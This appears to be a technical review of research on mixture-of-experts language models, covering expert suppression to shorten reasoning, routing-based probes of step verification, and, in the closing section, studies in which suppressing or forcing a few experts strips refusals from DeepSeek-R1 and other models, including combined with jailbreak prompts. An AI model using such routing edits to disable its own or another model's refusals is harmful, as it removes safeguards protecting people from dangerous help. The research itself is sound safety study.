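Wang and colleagues also suppressed random sets of experts of the same size. This lengthened the output in 14 of 16 settings and often reduced accuracy, so the reduction in length is not a general effect of disturbing the router. However, the random sets are an imperfect control because behaviour-associated experts tend to run more often than average. Suppressing 200 of them probably removes more of the model's computation than suppressing 200 random ones. Sets associated with other behaviours are a better comparison, since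 the method for choosing them has the same bias towards frequently used experts.

### Suppressing one behaviour at a time

Overthinking appears to be mostly a matter of excessive checking, so reflection experts seem the obvious ones to suppress. Wang and colleagues tested four behaviours on 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Suppressed experts | Change in length | Rounds of checking after the answer |
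|---|---|---|
| Planning | −22% | fewer |
| Reflection | +5% | about the same |
| Restatement | +1% | more than twice as many |
| Execution | +52% | about the same |

Stronger suppression of the execution experts reduced accuracy to 40 per cent. Only the planning experts shortened the trace.

One of the problems shows how the edits differ. It asks how many battalions of 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers an army can form from 5 and 10, and the answer is 5 × 45 = 225. Each row below describes a single response:

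| Suppressed layer–expert pairs | Tokens | Rounds of checking | Reflection sentences | Planning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,494 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 200 planning | 1,076 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 reflection | 1,579 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 restatement | 1,866 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 30 execution | 1,758 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 100 execution | 16,384 | no answer | 19 | 40 |

With the reflection experts suppressed, the model expressed fewer doubts but wrote more planning sentences, such as "But let me check again", and derived the number 45 two more times. With the planning experts suppressed, it still expressed doubts about whether it had made a mistake, but it resolved each one in about a sentence.

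Suppressing 30 execution pairs made the model slower at arithmetic. It wrote out the factorials of 10 and 8 in full and divided one by the other through trial multiplications. With 100 pairs suppressed, it repeated a meaningless multiplication until it reached the token limit.

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues propose that each round of checking starts with a new plan, so a model with fewer doubts but intact planning continues to check. Without the restatement experts, they say, the model can't quote an earlier result and has to derive it again, which leads to another check. The second explanation is less convincing because the total length rose by only 1 per cent. If the number of rounds more than doubled, the rounds must have been short or something else in the trace must have shrunk.

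The result is puzzling partly because the labels count a proposal to check again as planning rather than reflection. If the labels had grouped such proposals with doubts as checking, suppressing the checking experts might have shortened the trace. The experiment doesn't show that a general ability to plan causes overthinking.

In the battalion example, Wang and colleagues also suppressed 200 planning pairs but only 100 reflection pairs, so suppressing more reflection pairs might have had a different effect.

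Even so, the experiment shows that knowing when experts run is a poor guide to the effect of suppressing them. The reflection experts ran more often during reflection, and suppressing them in the battalion problem reduced the number of reflection sentences. Yet the traces became longer on average, where a researcher would probably have predicted shorter ones, because the rest of the model responds to the change.

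### Steering only before or after the first answer

On MATH500, models often reach an answer early and spend most of the trace confirming it. The first answer appeared a median of 8 per cent of the way through the trace in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 11 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 21 per cent in Gemma 4. Between 82 and 88 per cent of planning sentences came after this first answer.

If the traces that Wang and colleagues used to choose the planning experts had a similar structure, most of the planning sentences in them were proposals to check a finished answer. The "planning experts" may then mostly be experts that run when the model starts another check, rather than when it plans its approach to a problem.

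To find out where suppression shortens reasoning, Wang and colleagues split Qwen3.6's traces on 100 MATH500 problems at the first answer and suppressed the planning experts only before or only after that point. With suppression only before the first answer, the model reached that answer after 422 tokens instead of 441, and the rest of the trace was as long as usual. Suppression only after the first answer made the trace about as short as suppression throughout.

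So the edit barely affects the reasoning before the first answer, at least on problems the model can solve in a few hundred tokens. Suppressing planning could do more damage on harder problems, where the model may have to try several approaches before it has any answer. Accuracy on AIME didn't fall, which is reassuring, but Wang and colleagues report the split test only for MATH500.

Steering after the first answer also raised accuracy from 84 to 97 per cent, a surprisingly large gain. In the main test, steering the same model on all 500 problems raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. If the extra checks had often led the model to change correct answers to wrong ones, the main test should have shown a much larger gain.

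The token limit is a more likely explanation. In the main test, models had 16,384 tokens for reasoning and another 4,096 for the answer, so a model that ran out of reasoning tokens could presumably still answer. The split test appears to have had a single limit of 16,384 tokens. A model that was still checking at that point would have given no final answer, and Wang and colleagues counted the unfinished battalion response as incorrect. The typical trace was probably around 5,500 tokens long (441 divided by 0.08), so some were plausibly three times as long. Suppression would then have raised accuracy by letting the model finish, without improving its reasoning. Counting the responses that reached the limit would settle the question.

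### Rewinding to the start of a new check

The split test locates the effect but doesn't show what the model does differently, so Wang and colleagues found 314 points in Qwen3.6's unmodified traces where the model had already given an answer and was about to begin a new stage. They went back about 16 tokens from each point and generated the next 170 or so twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the planning experts suppressed.

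They then classified the first planning sentence by keywords. Terms such as "final" and "format" marked it as wrapping up, and terms such as "alternative" and "another way" marked it as taking a new angle. A third version suppressed the experts only for the preceding stage or for 100 tokens.

| Planning experts | Wrap-up | New angle | Reasoning ends within about 170 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23 | 23 | 5% |
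| Suppressed throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Suppressed briefly | 43 | 21 | 6% |

In one example, after verifying the roots of a cubic equation, the unmodified model went on to refine its explanation of a substitution. With the planning experts suppressed, it stated the roots and finished. Wang and colleagues conclude that the suppressed model can still plan, but that it next plans to finish instead of checking again.

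The counts only partly support this. The keywords classified just 46 of the 314 unmodified continuations and 79 of the suppressed ones as wrap-ups or new angles, leaving about three quarters or more of each set unclassified. Suppression added 45 wrap-ups but removed only 12 new angles, so most of the additional wrap-ups replaced continuations that the keywords didn't classify. The keywords could also pick up a change in phrasing without a change of plan.

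The share of continuations in which the reasoning ended is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on keywords. A rough calculation suggests that its rise from 5 to 17 per cent is large enough to account for the savings. If every stretch of 170 tokens had a 5 per cent chance of ending the reasoning, the model would continue for an average of 170/0.05, or 3,400 tokens, after its first answer. With a 17 per cent chance, it would continue for 1,000. Adding the 441 and 422 tokens before the first answer gives totals of 3,841 and 1,422, a reduction of 63 per cent, compared with the measured saving of 62.4 per cent on MATH500. The match is partly luck, since the rates are rounded and the 314 points are not a random sample of the trace.

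The effect lasts only while the experts are suppressed. After brief suppression, wrap-ups were still more common than usual, but the reasoning was barely more likely to end. In one trace, the model wrote that it was done and would give its final answer, then began the postponed check as soon as the suppression stopped.

The effects of other routing edits can continue after the steering stops. Athmaram and colleagues forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use the experts for clock times after a colon in program code, and it wrote digits instead of the name of a data type. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.60, compared with 0.79 for steering every token, because the digits already written made further digits likely. A sentence announcing the end of the reasoning doesn't seem to affect the text after it as strongly.

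### When the extra checks are useful

Wang and colleagues present suppression as a way to shorten reasoning, not improve it. The method removes checks, so it should be safe only where those checks are mostly redundant. Consistent with this, it shortened reasoning by an average of 43.2 per cent on MATH500 and AICrypto, but by only 24.9 per cent on the harder AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes a case in which shorter reasoning was worse. Including a long input with olympiad problems made two models check their work less and write shorter traces. Appending "Wait, let's check everything again" to those traces made the models reason for longer and improved their accuracy. This doesn't contradict *Routes of Reasoning*, because the shortening had a different cause, but it suggests testing planning suppression on problems where the first answer is often wrong.

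The method also requires choosing a set of experts for each combination of model and benchmark, and for AIME, Wang and colleagues had only 15 development problems to do this with. The largest model they tested was gpt-oss-120b, so it is unknown whether planning suppression would work on DeepSeek-R1, which has more than five times as many parameters and a different kind of router.

### Boosting experts to improve reasoning over images

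*Seeing but Not Thinking*, which studies models that read both images and text, reports that boosting experts can improve accuracy when the router underuses them. One of them, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, solved 92.8 per cent of MATH500 problems as text but only 87.4 to 89.0 per cent when it received the same text as an image. For problems the model solved only as text, GPT-5.2 attributed about 70 per cent of the image failures to reasoning rather than misreading.

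The model failed similarly on a problem from another dataset, in which a beanstalk starts at 4 feet, doubles in height every day and has to grow past a window at 20 feet. It read all the numbers correctly but counted the starting height as day 1, so it answered four days instead of three.

The researchers suggest this happens because images make the router less likely to choose the experts needed for reasoning. To test this, they compared routing for text and image versions of each prompt. In the middle layers, the difference was larger for the image styles with lower accuracy. However, they tested only three styles, so this order would occur by chance one time in six.

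The researchers then looked for "domain experts". For mathematics, these ran on a much larger share of tokens in mathematics problems than in general instructions, by more than 30 percentage points. They tried two ways of boosting them. The soft version adds a fraction of the logits' standard deviation $\sigma$ to each domain expert's logit:

$$z_i' = z_i + \lambda \sigma$$

The hard version sets the logit to about the maximum in the layer, which is almost the same as SteerMoE's forcing rule. In the toy layer, $\sigma$ is about 0.99. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the soft version raises expert 1's logit from 0.5 to 0.99, just below expert 4's 1.0, so the selection doesn't change. The hard version would make expert 1 run and give it about half the gate weight. Soft boosting therefore matters mainly when the router has nearly selected an expert or has already selected it with a low weight.

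Average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Model | Original | Soft boost | Hard boost | Soft boost of random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.65 | 31.01 | 29.38 | 27.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.24 | 60.72 | 56.42 | 56.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 49.10 | 44.68 | 47.14 |

Soft boosting raised accuracy slightly on all six benchmarks for both Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout. The largest gain the paper highlights was 3.17 points, for Kimi-VL on a set of problems with geometric figures and graphs. On MATH500 problems shown as images, Qwen3-VL improved from 88.20 to 89.42 per cent, closing about a quarter of the gap to its accuracy on the text version. If poor routing causes the rest of the gap, soft boosting doesn't correct that routing.

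Hard boosting did worse than no edit in two of the three models. The damage was greatest in Llama 4 Scout, which selects only one routed expert per token, so a forced expert completely replaces the router's choice. This may help explain why boosting experts didn't reliably improve accuracy in *Routes of Reasoning*, since SteerMoE's rule for forcing experts is similarly abrupt.

The random experts are again a weak control. Domain experts already run often on mathematics, so boosting them mostly reinforces the router's existing choices, while boosting random experts brings in ones that are normally left out for good reason. The paper also compares layer ranges on the same benchmarks it uses for its main results, so the gains may be slightly larger than they would be on new problems.

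A better test of the choice of experts compares experts chosen from two kinds of mathematics. On the geometry and graph problems, boosting experts chosen from text versions of those problems raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 1.91 points, while boosting experts chosen from school arithmetic raised it by only 0.25. In Llama 4 Scout, the matched experts raised accuracy by 1.02 points, and the arithmetic experts lowered it by 1.01. The choice mattered less in Kimi-VL, where the matched experts raised accuracy by 3.17 points and the arithmetic experts by 1.90. In these experiments, the experts' association with a particular kind of problem, rather than with mathematics as a whole, helped to predict the effect of boosting them.

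## Whether a verdict on a reasoning step follows the routing

In RouteVerify, a set of experiments on nine MoE reasoning models, Du and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict on a step, when it checks its work, follows the information that a probe can read from the router. Probes on router logits could tell correct steps from wrong ones, and replacing the logits changed the models' verdicts. But replacement logits from a wrong step rarely pushed a verdict further towards "incorrect" than those from a correct step did.

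Even if routing contains information about correctness, and changing the routing changes the verdict, the model may not use that information to reach its verdict. The edit could have changed the verdict merely by disturbing the model.

### Two solutions that differ in one step

Du and colleagues tested on 290 pairs of solutions from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems. The two solutions in a pair are identical up to one step, which is correct in one solution and contains the first error in the other. Five volunteers checked 10 per cent of the *PRMBench* results and accepted over 92 per cent of the changes in that sample as correct and reasonable. Du and colleagues did not review the labels independently. If the labels are as reliable as those in the volunteers' sample, up to about 23 of the 290 pairs may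 be faulty.

The model reads the problem and the solution up to and including the step in question, then has to answer CORRECT or INCORRECT. Du and colleagues measure how strongly it leans towards one answer with the verification margin:

$$M = \frac{\log p(\text{INCORRECT})}{n_I} - \frac{\log p(\text{CORRECT})}{n_C}$$

Here $n_I$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of tokens in the two words. A positive margin favours INCORRECT. If each word were a single token, a margin of 2 would make INCORRECT about 7.4 times as probable as CORRECT.

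Without any intervention, the models' accuracy in judging the steps ranged from 57 per cent for OLMoE to 79 per cent for Gemma 4, where guessing gives 50. OLMoE never rejected a correct step but caught only 13 per cent of the errors, so it had little ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones for routing to influence.

The intervention is activation replacement, also known as activation patching. Du and colleagues record a model's internal values while it processes one solution, the donor, and insert them while it processes another, the receiver. The receiver's text stays the same. They replaced values at three places:

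| Replaced values | What still comes from the receiver in that layer |
|---|---|
| Router logits | The hidden state that the selected experts process |
| Combined output of the routed experts | The residual stream, and any shared expert's output |
| Residual stream after the experts | Nothing at the replaced tokens |

Du and colleagues replaced the logits in either one fixed layer or all MoE layers at once, and for either a few tokens of the step or the whole step. The model then selected and weighted experts by its usual rule.

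### Two measures of the effect

The measure $T$ swaps values within a pair. Let $C$ be the correct solution and $E$ the erroneous one, and let $M(C \leftarrow E)$ be the margin for $C$ after it receives values from $E$. Then

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,(M(C \leftarrow E) - M(C)) - (M(E \leftarrow C) - M(E))\,\big]$$

$T$ is positive if, on average, each verdict moves towards the donor's label. This looks like a test of whether the verdict follows the donor's correctness, but it isn't one. Suppose the model starts with a margin of −2 on the correct step and +2 on the wrong one, and that any replacement confuses it so much that both margins become 0. Then

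$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 + 2) - (0 - 2)\big] = 2$$

even though the donor's correctness played no part.

The measure $D$ keeps the receiver fixed and changes only the donor. Du and colleagues took both donors from another problem, with a similar type of error at a similar position where possible. For a receiver $r$,

$$D = M(r \leftarrow E') - M(r \leftarrow C')$$

where $E'$ and $C'$ are the wrong and correct solutions to the other problem. They then averaged $D$ over the two receivers in each pair. A positive value means that values from a wrong step push the verdict further towards INCORRECT than values from a correct step.

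In the example, both donors leave the margin at 0, so $D$ is 0. Now suppose instead that a donor with the opposite label moves the margin to 0, while a donor with the same label leaves it alone. $T$ is still 2, but $D$ is now 2 as well:

| Effect of the replacement | Correct receiver: wrong donor / correct donor | Wrong receiver: wrong donor / correct donor | $T$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses the model whatever the donor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 | 0 |
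| Depends on the donor's correctness | 0 / −2 | +2 / 0 | 2 | 2 |

### Reading correctness from the router

Du and colleagues trained linear probes on one layer's router logits to tell correct steps from wrong ones, and tested them on problems not used in training. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88 in eight models. They had no suitable recordings for the ninth, OLMoE.

Wording explains part of this. A classifier given only word statistics from the judged step reached an AUC of 0.743. The router probes beat it by 0.06 to 0.12 in five models and by 0.15 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the test was set up slightly differently. But in another comparison for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router probe scored 0.777 and the text classifier 0.795, so the router probes' advantage is uncertain.

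The words may be so informative partly because the wrong steps in PRMBench are GPT-4o rewrites. One error category consists of false statements made with high confidence, which may have a recognisable tone. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting GPT-4o's style.

For two models, Du and colleagues also compared the logits with the selections that the router made from them:

| Input to the probe | AUC, GLM-4.7-Flash | AUC, gpt-oss-120b |
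|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| Router's input | 0.872 | 0.885 |
| Router logits | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Gate weights of the selected experts | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| List of selected experts | 0.701 | 0.670 |

The logits retain most of the information, much more than the selections do. Some of the information the probe uses may therefore be in scores that the layer discards. The sparse gate weights may also be harder for a linear probe to use, especially with only 580 examples.

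Routing can also help to detect false statements outside mathematics. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false claims. The inputs included the entropy of the router's probabilities, the distribution of expert use and the similarity of the selected experts' outputs. The classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens. But they also received measures of the hidden states and attention, so these scores don't show how much routing contributed.

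### Replacing the routing changes the verdict

Replacing the router logits in a single layer had very little effect. Replacing them over the whole step gave a $T$ at most 5.9 per cent of that from replacing the residual stream in the same layer. Yet when Du and colleagues replaced the logits for only the last token, at least one selected expert changed in 35 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most of these changes evidently had little effect on the verdict.

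Replacing the logits in all layers for the whole step had a much larger effect. $T$ was positive in all nine models and ranged from 25 to 134 per cent of the single-layer residual effect. Between 6 and 23 per cent of verdicts flipped.

To test whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect, Du and colleagues added random numbers to the logits, scaled to match the size of the real swap at each token and layer. The real swap had a larger $T$ in all nine models, but in OLMoE the difference was barely above zero and became uncertain when they left out nine pairs whose errors were circular or redundant reasoning.

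The random change still accounts for a good deal of the effect. Subtracting the reported differences from the real swap's $T$ shows that the random change produced between about 16 per cent of that value in Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano and 75 per cent in OLMoE, with 59 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In eight of the nine models, routing from a different problem also moved the verdict more than routing from the same problem. On average, the different problem's logits differed from the receiver's own by about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the same problem's logits did. So $T$ seems to depend partly on how poorly the borrowed routing suits the text, which is unrelated to whether the donor step is correct.

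The size of the shift supports the same conclusion. In the worked example, the original gap between the two margins is 4 and $T$ is 2, so a ratio of 0.5 means the gap has closed. A higher ratio means the verdicts have started to follow the donors' labels instead of the text being judged. When routing was swapped in all layers, the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.34. The swap made the models less able to distinguish the two steps, but it did not, on average, reverse the verdicts in any of the nine. Replacing the residual stream in one layer gave a ratio as high as 0.90, and in four models it cut accuracy to between 27 and 37 per cent, well below chance.

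### The change rarely depends on the donor's correctness

When Du and colleagues replaced the logits of the last token in one layer, $D$ was indistinguishable from zero in all nine models. They then measured it for routing in all layers and over the whole step. The table compares these results with $D$ for the residual stream, which they replaced only at the last token of one layer. Brackets give 95 per cent intervals:

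| Model | $T$, all-layer routing | $D$, all-layer routing | $D$, single-layer residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.58 | −0.085 [−0.187, 0.017] | 0.660 [0.571, 0.751] |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.35 | 0.011 [−0.028, 0.049] | 0.013 [−0.005, 0.033] |
| Gemma 4 | 1.21 | 0.221 [−0.011, 0.455] | 0.715 [0.532, 0.907] |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.070 [0.018, 0.123] | 0.119 [0.091, 0.147] |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.43 | −0.005 [−0.039, 0.029] | 0.196 [0.166, 0.227] |
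| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.23 | −0.013 [−0.036, 0.011] | 0.168 [0.135, 0.202] |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.22 | 0.013 [−0.005, 0.030] | 0.131 [0.113, 0.150] |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.14 | −0.003 [−0.013, 0.007] | 0.071 [0.061, 0.081] |
| OLMoE | 0.19 | 0.016 [−0.038, 0.071] | 0.148 [0.097, 0.204] |

Only gpt-oss-20b has an interval for routing that is entirely above zero. On its correct receivers, switching from a correct to a wrong donor changed about 29 verdicts to INCORRECT and 12 to CORRECT. This result is tentative because Du and colleagues did not correct for testing nine models. By a rough calculation, the standard correction would widen the interval just enough to include zero.

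The two measures contrast most clearly in gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. Its $D$ is almost exactly zero, although $T$ alone would make it the best candidate for a model whose verdict follows its routing. Replacing all the routing in this model moved the verdict more than replacing the residual stream in one layer did.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no effect, so Du and colleagues also compared $D$ with $T$. If a donor with the receiver's own label changed nothing, and donors from other problems had the same effect as those in the pair, $D$ would equal $T$. The ratio $D/T$ therefore roughly measures how much of the routing effect depends on correctness. The upper end of its interval was below 7 per cent in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, and below 15 per cent in two more. It was about 38 per cent in Gemma 4 and OLMoE, so a sizeable dependence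 is still possible in those models.

Gemma 4's result also depends on how the margin treats word length. Its tokenizer splits INCORRECT into three tokens and CORRECT into two. If the margin uses total instead of average log probabilities, $D$ for all-layer routing is 0.549, and its interval (0.003 to 1.102) just excludes zero.

The choice of donor can affect verdicts even when $D$ is near zero. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching between the correct and the wrong donor changed 15 per cent of verdicts, but the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. This suggests that they came from other differences between the donors.

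### What the residual stream adds

For the residual stream, $D$ was clearly positive in eight models but not in Qwen3.6. $D$ can therefore detect a dependence on correctness. But correct and wrong donor steps also differ in wording, so Du and colleagues tested whether wording could produce the effect.

For 195 of the 290 pairs, two of their experiments had used different donors with the same label. They used the text classifier to identify the donor whose wording looked more like an error, then compared the margin under that donor with the margin under the other. A large positive difference in this placebo test would mean that error-like wording alone can shift the verdict when correctness stays the same. Six of the eight models they could test passed. Qwen3.6 failed because it had no clear $D$ to explain. In OLMoE, the placebo effect was 0.111, about two thirds of the real effect of 0.169.

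The result depends somewhat on how the test is set up. When donors were ranked by word count instead of by the text classifier, five models passed. In a separate check, Du and colleagues used only the 80 pairs in which the wrong donor's wording looked no more like an error than the correct donor's. $D$ was still positive in seven of the eight models but vanished in OLMoE. Most of the residual effects are therefore probably not due to individual words, but the tests can't exclude subtler features of style.

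The comparison between routing and the residual stream is uneven because a residual swap replaces more of the computation. It brings in what earlier layers and attention have computed about the donor step, including parts of the hidden state that do not affect the current layer's routing. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that this unused part of the hidden state predicted the next layer's first-choice expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with only about 35 per cent for the part that determines the current layer's first choice.

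Replacing the routed experts' output is a fairer comparison, because a layer's routing can affect later layers only through this output. In one layer at the last token, $D$ for the expert output was positive in five models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma 4, GLM-4.7-Flash, OLMoE and gpt-oss-120b. $D$ for the router logits was not positive in any model.

The difference between these results can be traced to what the experts process. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, split a change in the routed experts' output into two terms. If the hidden state changes from $h$ to $h'$ and the gate weights from $g$ to $g'$, the output changes by

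$$\sum_i (g_i' - g_i)\, E_i(h) \;+\; \sum_i g_i' \,\big(E_i(h') - E_i(h)\big)$$

The left sum is the routing term, the change in output from sending the same content through different experts. The right sum is the content term, the change from sending different content through the same experts. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and outputs of 10 and 4. The weights then change to 0.6 and 0.4, and the outputs to 13 and 5. The routing term is −0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or −0.6, and the content term is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2. They add up to 1.6, the full change from 8.2 to 9.8.

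In RouteVerify's terms, a single-layer logit swap introduces only a routing term, while an expert-output swap introduces both a routing term and a content term. If the content term carries the information about correctness, only the output swap should produce a positive $D$, as it did in those five models.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested the routing and content terms separately on medical questions, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each model read a question with and without a worked example, and the terms were calculated from the difference between the two runs. Adding the routing term in every MoE layer changed the model's most probable next token in 3.1 to 4.0 per cent of cases. Random noise of the same size changed it 58 to 74 per cent as often. The content term's effect depended much more on its direction. It was 5.6 to 80 times as strong as the effect of equal-sized noise,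 while the routing term's effect was at most about twice as strong.

These experiments changed the context of a question, not the correctness of a step, so they don't test the same thing as $D$. But they do suggest that routing changes affect a model largely by disturbing it. The effect of a single layer is so small partly because the routing term is small compared with the residual stream it is added to. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the term was about 13 per cent of the MoE layer's output but only 2 per cent of the residual stream.

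### What the null result leaves open

Du and colleagues measured $D$ for both routing and the residual stream under the same conditions only at the last token of one layer. They measured it for all-layer routing only over the whole step, and they have no matching result for the residual stream. Replacing a whole step requires pairing tokens from two steps about different problems, which may differ in length. They paired tokens by relative position. If the receiver step has 11 tokens and the donor step 21, the receiver tokens take their logits from every second donor token, so a digit might get the routing of a comma or a verb. This mismatch could hide a weak signal about correctness. Measuring $D$ for all-layer routing at the last token alone would remove most of the problem.

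The swap is also limited to the tokens of the judged step, so the model still uses its own routing when it reads the request for a verdict and produces the answer. If routing contributes to the judgement mainly at that point, the experiment would miss it. The experiment also cannot show whether a few individual experts respond to correctness, because it replaces the scores of all experts in a layer together.

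Judging a given step is also a narrower task than noticing a mistake in the middle of one's own long reasoning trace, because the model is asked explicitly about the step. A model reasoning freely must also decide when to check its work and what to do about an error. A model can do one of these tasks without the other. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues found that suppressing experts associated with reflection did not consistently shorten the reasoning.

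*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su et al., 2026) studied free reasoning, mostly in models without experts. A linear probe on the hidden states of a small Qwen model predicted whether a solution would reach the wrong answer, with an AUC of 0.95. After the first step alone, the AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. But the team could not use this signal to improve the reasoning much. Steering the hidden state away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four points, and using the probe to choose among 12 solutions did worse than a majority vote (62 against 75 per cent).

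Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their strongest test doesn't quite establish this. Mixing the small model's hidden states equally with those from a correct solution reduced its accuracy from 65 per cent to zero, and an edit that destroys the output can't show whether the model normally uses the signal. Still, the experiments give a reason not to assume that RouteVerify's residual result would carry over to free reasoning, where an edit would have to repair the computation that produces the next step, which is harder than changing a verdict on a finished one.

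Du and colleagues also tested natural errors, which arose in models' own solutions, in a smaller experiment on 64 pairs from ProcessBench. Replacing the residual stream again produced a larger $T$ than replacing router logits in one layer, in all three models. They did not measure $D$ there, so we don't know whether the shift depends on the donor's correctness for natural errors.

Du and colleagues assembled the main 290 pairs retrospectively from existing data. They added several analyses after the main experiments, including the placebo test and the ratio of $D$ to $T$, and their intervals don't account for the number of comparisons. They also set aside another 290 pairs that they have not yet used. Repeating the tests on those pairs would show whether gpt-oss-20b really differs from the other eight models.

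## Forcing and suppressing experts to change refusal and other safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is easier to measure than planning or checking, because a reply usually either answers the request or declines it. In 2025, three research teams reported that suppressing a small set of experts made models answer requests they would otherwise have refused. The teams concluded that much of the refusal behaviour depends on these experts.

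Experiments from 2026 support only part of this claim. Suppressing the chosen experts reduces refusals, and it had more effect than suppressing random experts where researchers compared the two. But in two of three models, experts that ran more often on harmful requests were no better for steering refusal than random ones. Routing also differs less between refusals and compliant responses than between topics.

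### Ten experts in DeepSeek-R1

Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, looked for refusal experts in DeepSeek-R1. They asked the model 756 questions about what happened at a given time and place, including some combinations it was likely to treat as sensitive. The model refused some and answered others directly, in both cases with an empty reasoning trace. For the rest, it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

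They counted how often each expert ran on each question's tokens. Out of 14,848 experts, they chose the ten whose average count was highest for refused questions relative to the other questions. Whenever the router selected one of the ten, they set its gate weight to zero and rescaled the other weights, so no other expert took its place. In the toy layer, suppressing expert 2 this way would leave only expert 4 running. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues used on planning experts, expert 1 would run too.

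| Suppressed experts | Questions | Refusals that became answers | Answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen | 756 on times and places | about 40% | none |
| Ten random | 756 on times and places | about 9% | about 1% |
| Ten chosen | 1,360 on sensitive topics | 52% | about 1.3% |

The edit didn't lower the model's scores overall on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that tests general ability.

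The experts may be linked to the topic rather than to refusal. One clear cluster of refused questions was about places and events in China, so an expert that runs on the names of Chinese cities could have scored highly. The larger test doesn't rule this out, because its prompts came from collections of topics politically sensitive in China. The model also refused some questions about the Berlin Wall, so the link can't be to China alone. Dahlke and colleagues conclude that the ten experts correspond to refusal in general, but supporting that conclusion would require testing other kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime.

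The random set is a weak control, as in earlier studies, because the method favours experts that run often. Repeating the questions without any edit would also show how many refusals change by chance.

Forcing the same ten experts to run had a smaller effect on refusal. About 10 per cent of direct answers became refusals. Of the replies that had included reasoning, 17 per cent no longer did. Only 3.6 per cent became refusals, and most of the others that lost their reasoning became direct answers. The experts may therefore be partly associated with replying without reasoning, which is also how DeepSeek-R1 refuses these questions. The selection method only partly controls for this, by including direct answers in the comparison group.

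Dahlke and colleagues also applied the method to the language of the reasoning trace. They found ten experts that ran more often when the model reasoned in English about simple sums. Suppressing them switched the reasoning to Chinese for 10.75 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.25 per cent (a single prompt) when ten unrelated experts were suppressed. The contrast with unrelated experts is sharper than it was for refusal, although the effect is smaller.

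### The same request with two replies

Fayyaz and colleagues controlled for topic better when they tested SteerMoE on safety. They paired each harmful question with a refusal and with a harmful answer, then compared how often each expert ran on the two replies. Using the same question for both should cancel out most differences due to topic, but differences in wording remain because the refusals were stock apologies. An expert could therefore score highly because it processes apologies, even if it plays no part in the decision to refuse.

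To make models safer, they forced between 5 and 20 experts to run, depending on the model. To make models less safe, they suppressed experts, forced them to run, or did both. Making Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe involved 485 of its 6,144 layer–expert pairs, so the set was not especially small.

A separate safety classifier judged the replies. The table shows the percentage it classed as safe on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions:

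| Model | Steered towards unsafe | Unmodified | Steered towards safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52 | 82 | 86 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Steering could raise or lower the share of safe replies, but most of the models had little room to improve. The largest gain was 20 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 60 requests written to get around its safeguards, where safe replies rose from 7 to 27 per cent (from about 4 replies to 16). The largest drop from steering alone was 41 points, for Mixtral on another set of 100 requests.

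The random control is less convincing than it looks. Fayyaz and colleagues modified 100 random experts in gpt-oss-120b, and the model gave safe replies to all 50 AdvBench requests with each of three random sets. They report 0 per cent safe replies for their chosen experts, but the paper's main comparison gives that figure only when steering is combined with a known jailbreak prompt, meaning one designed to get around safeguards. Steering the chosen experts alone left 90 per cent of replies safe. If they tested the random sets without the jailbreak prompt, the fair comparison is 100 against 90 per cent, a difference of five replies.

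A test in other languages gives some evidence against the explanation that these experts only process the wording of refusals. Fayyaz and colleagues chose the experts using English text, then steered gpt-oss-120b on 315 harmful requests in three languages. Safe replies fell from 99.7 to 94.3 per cent in English, from 100 to 90.2 in Italian and from 99.4 to 87.9 in Thai. If the experts only processed English apologies, steering them should have had less effect in Thai, unless the model refused Thai requests in English.

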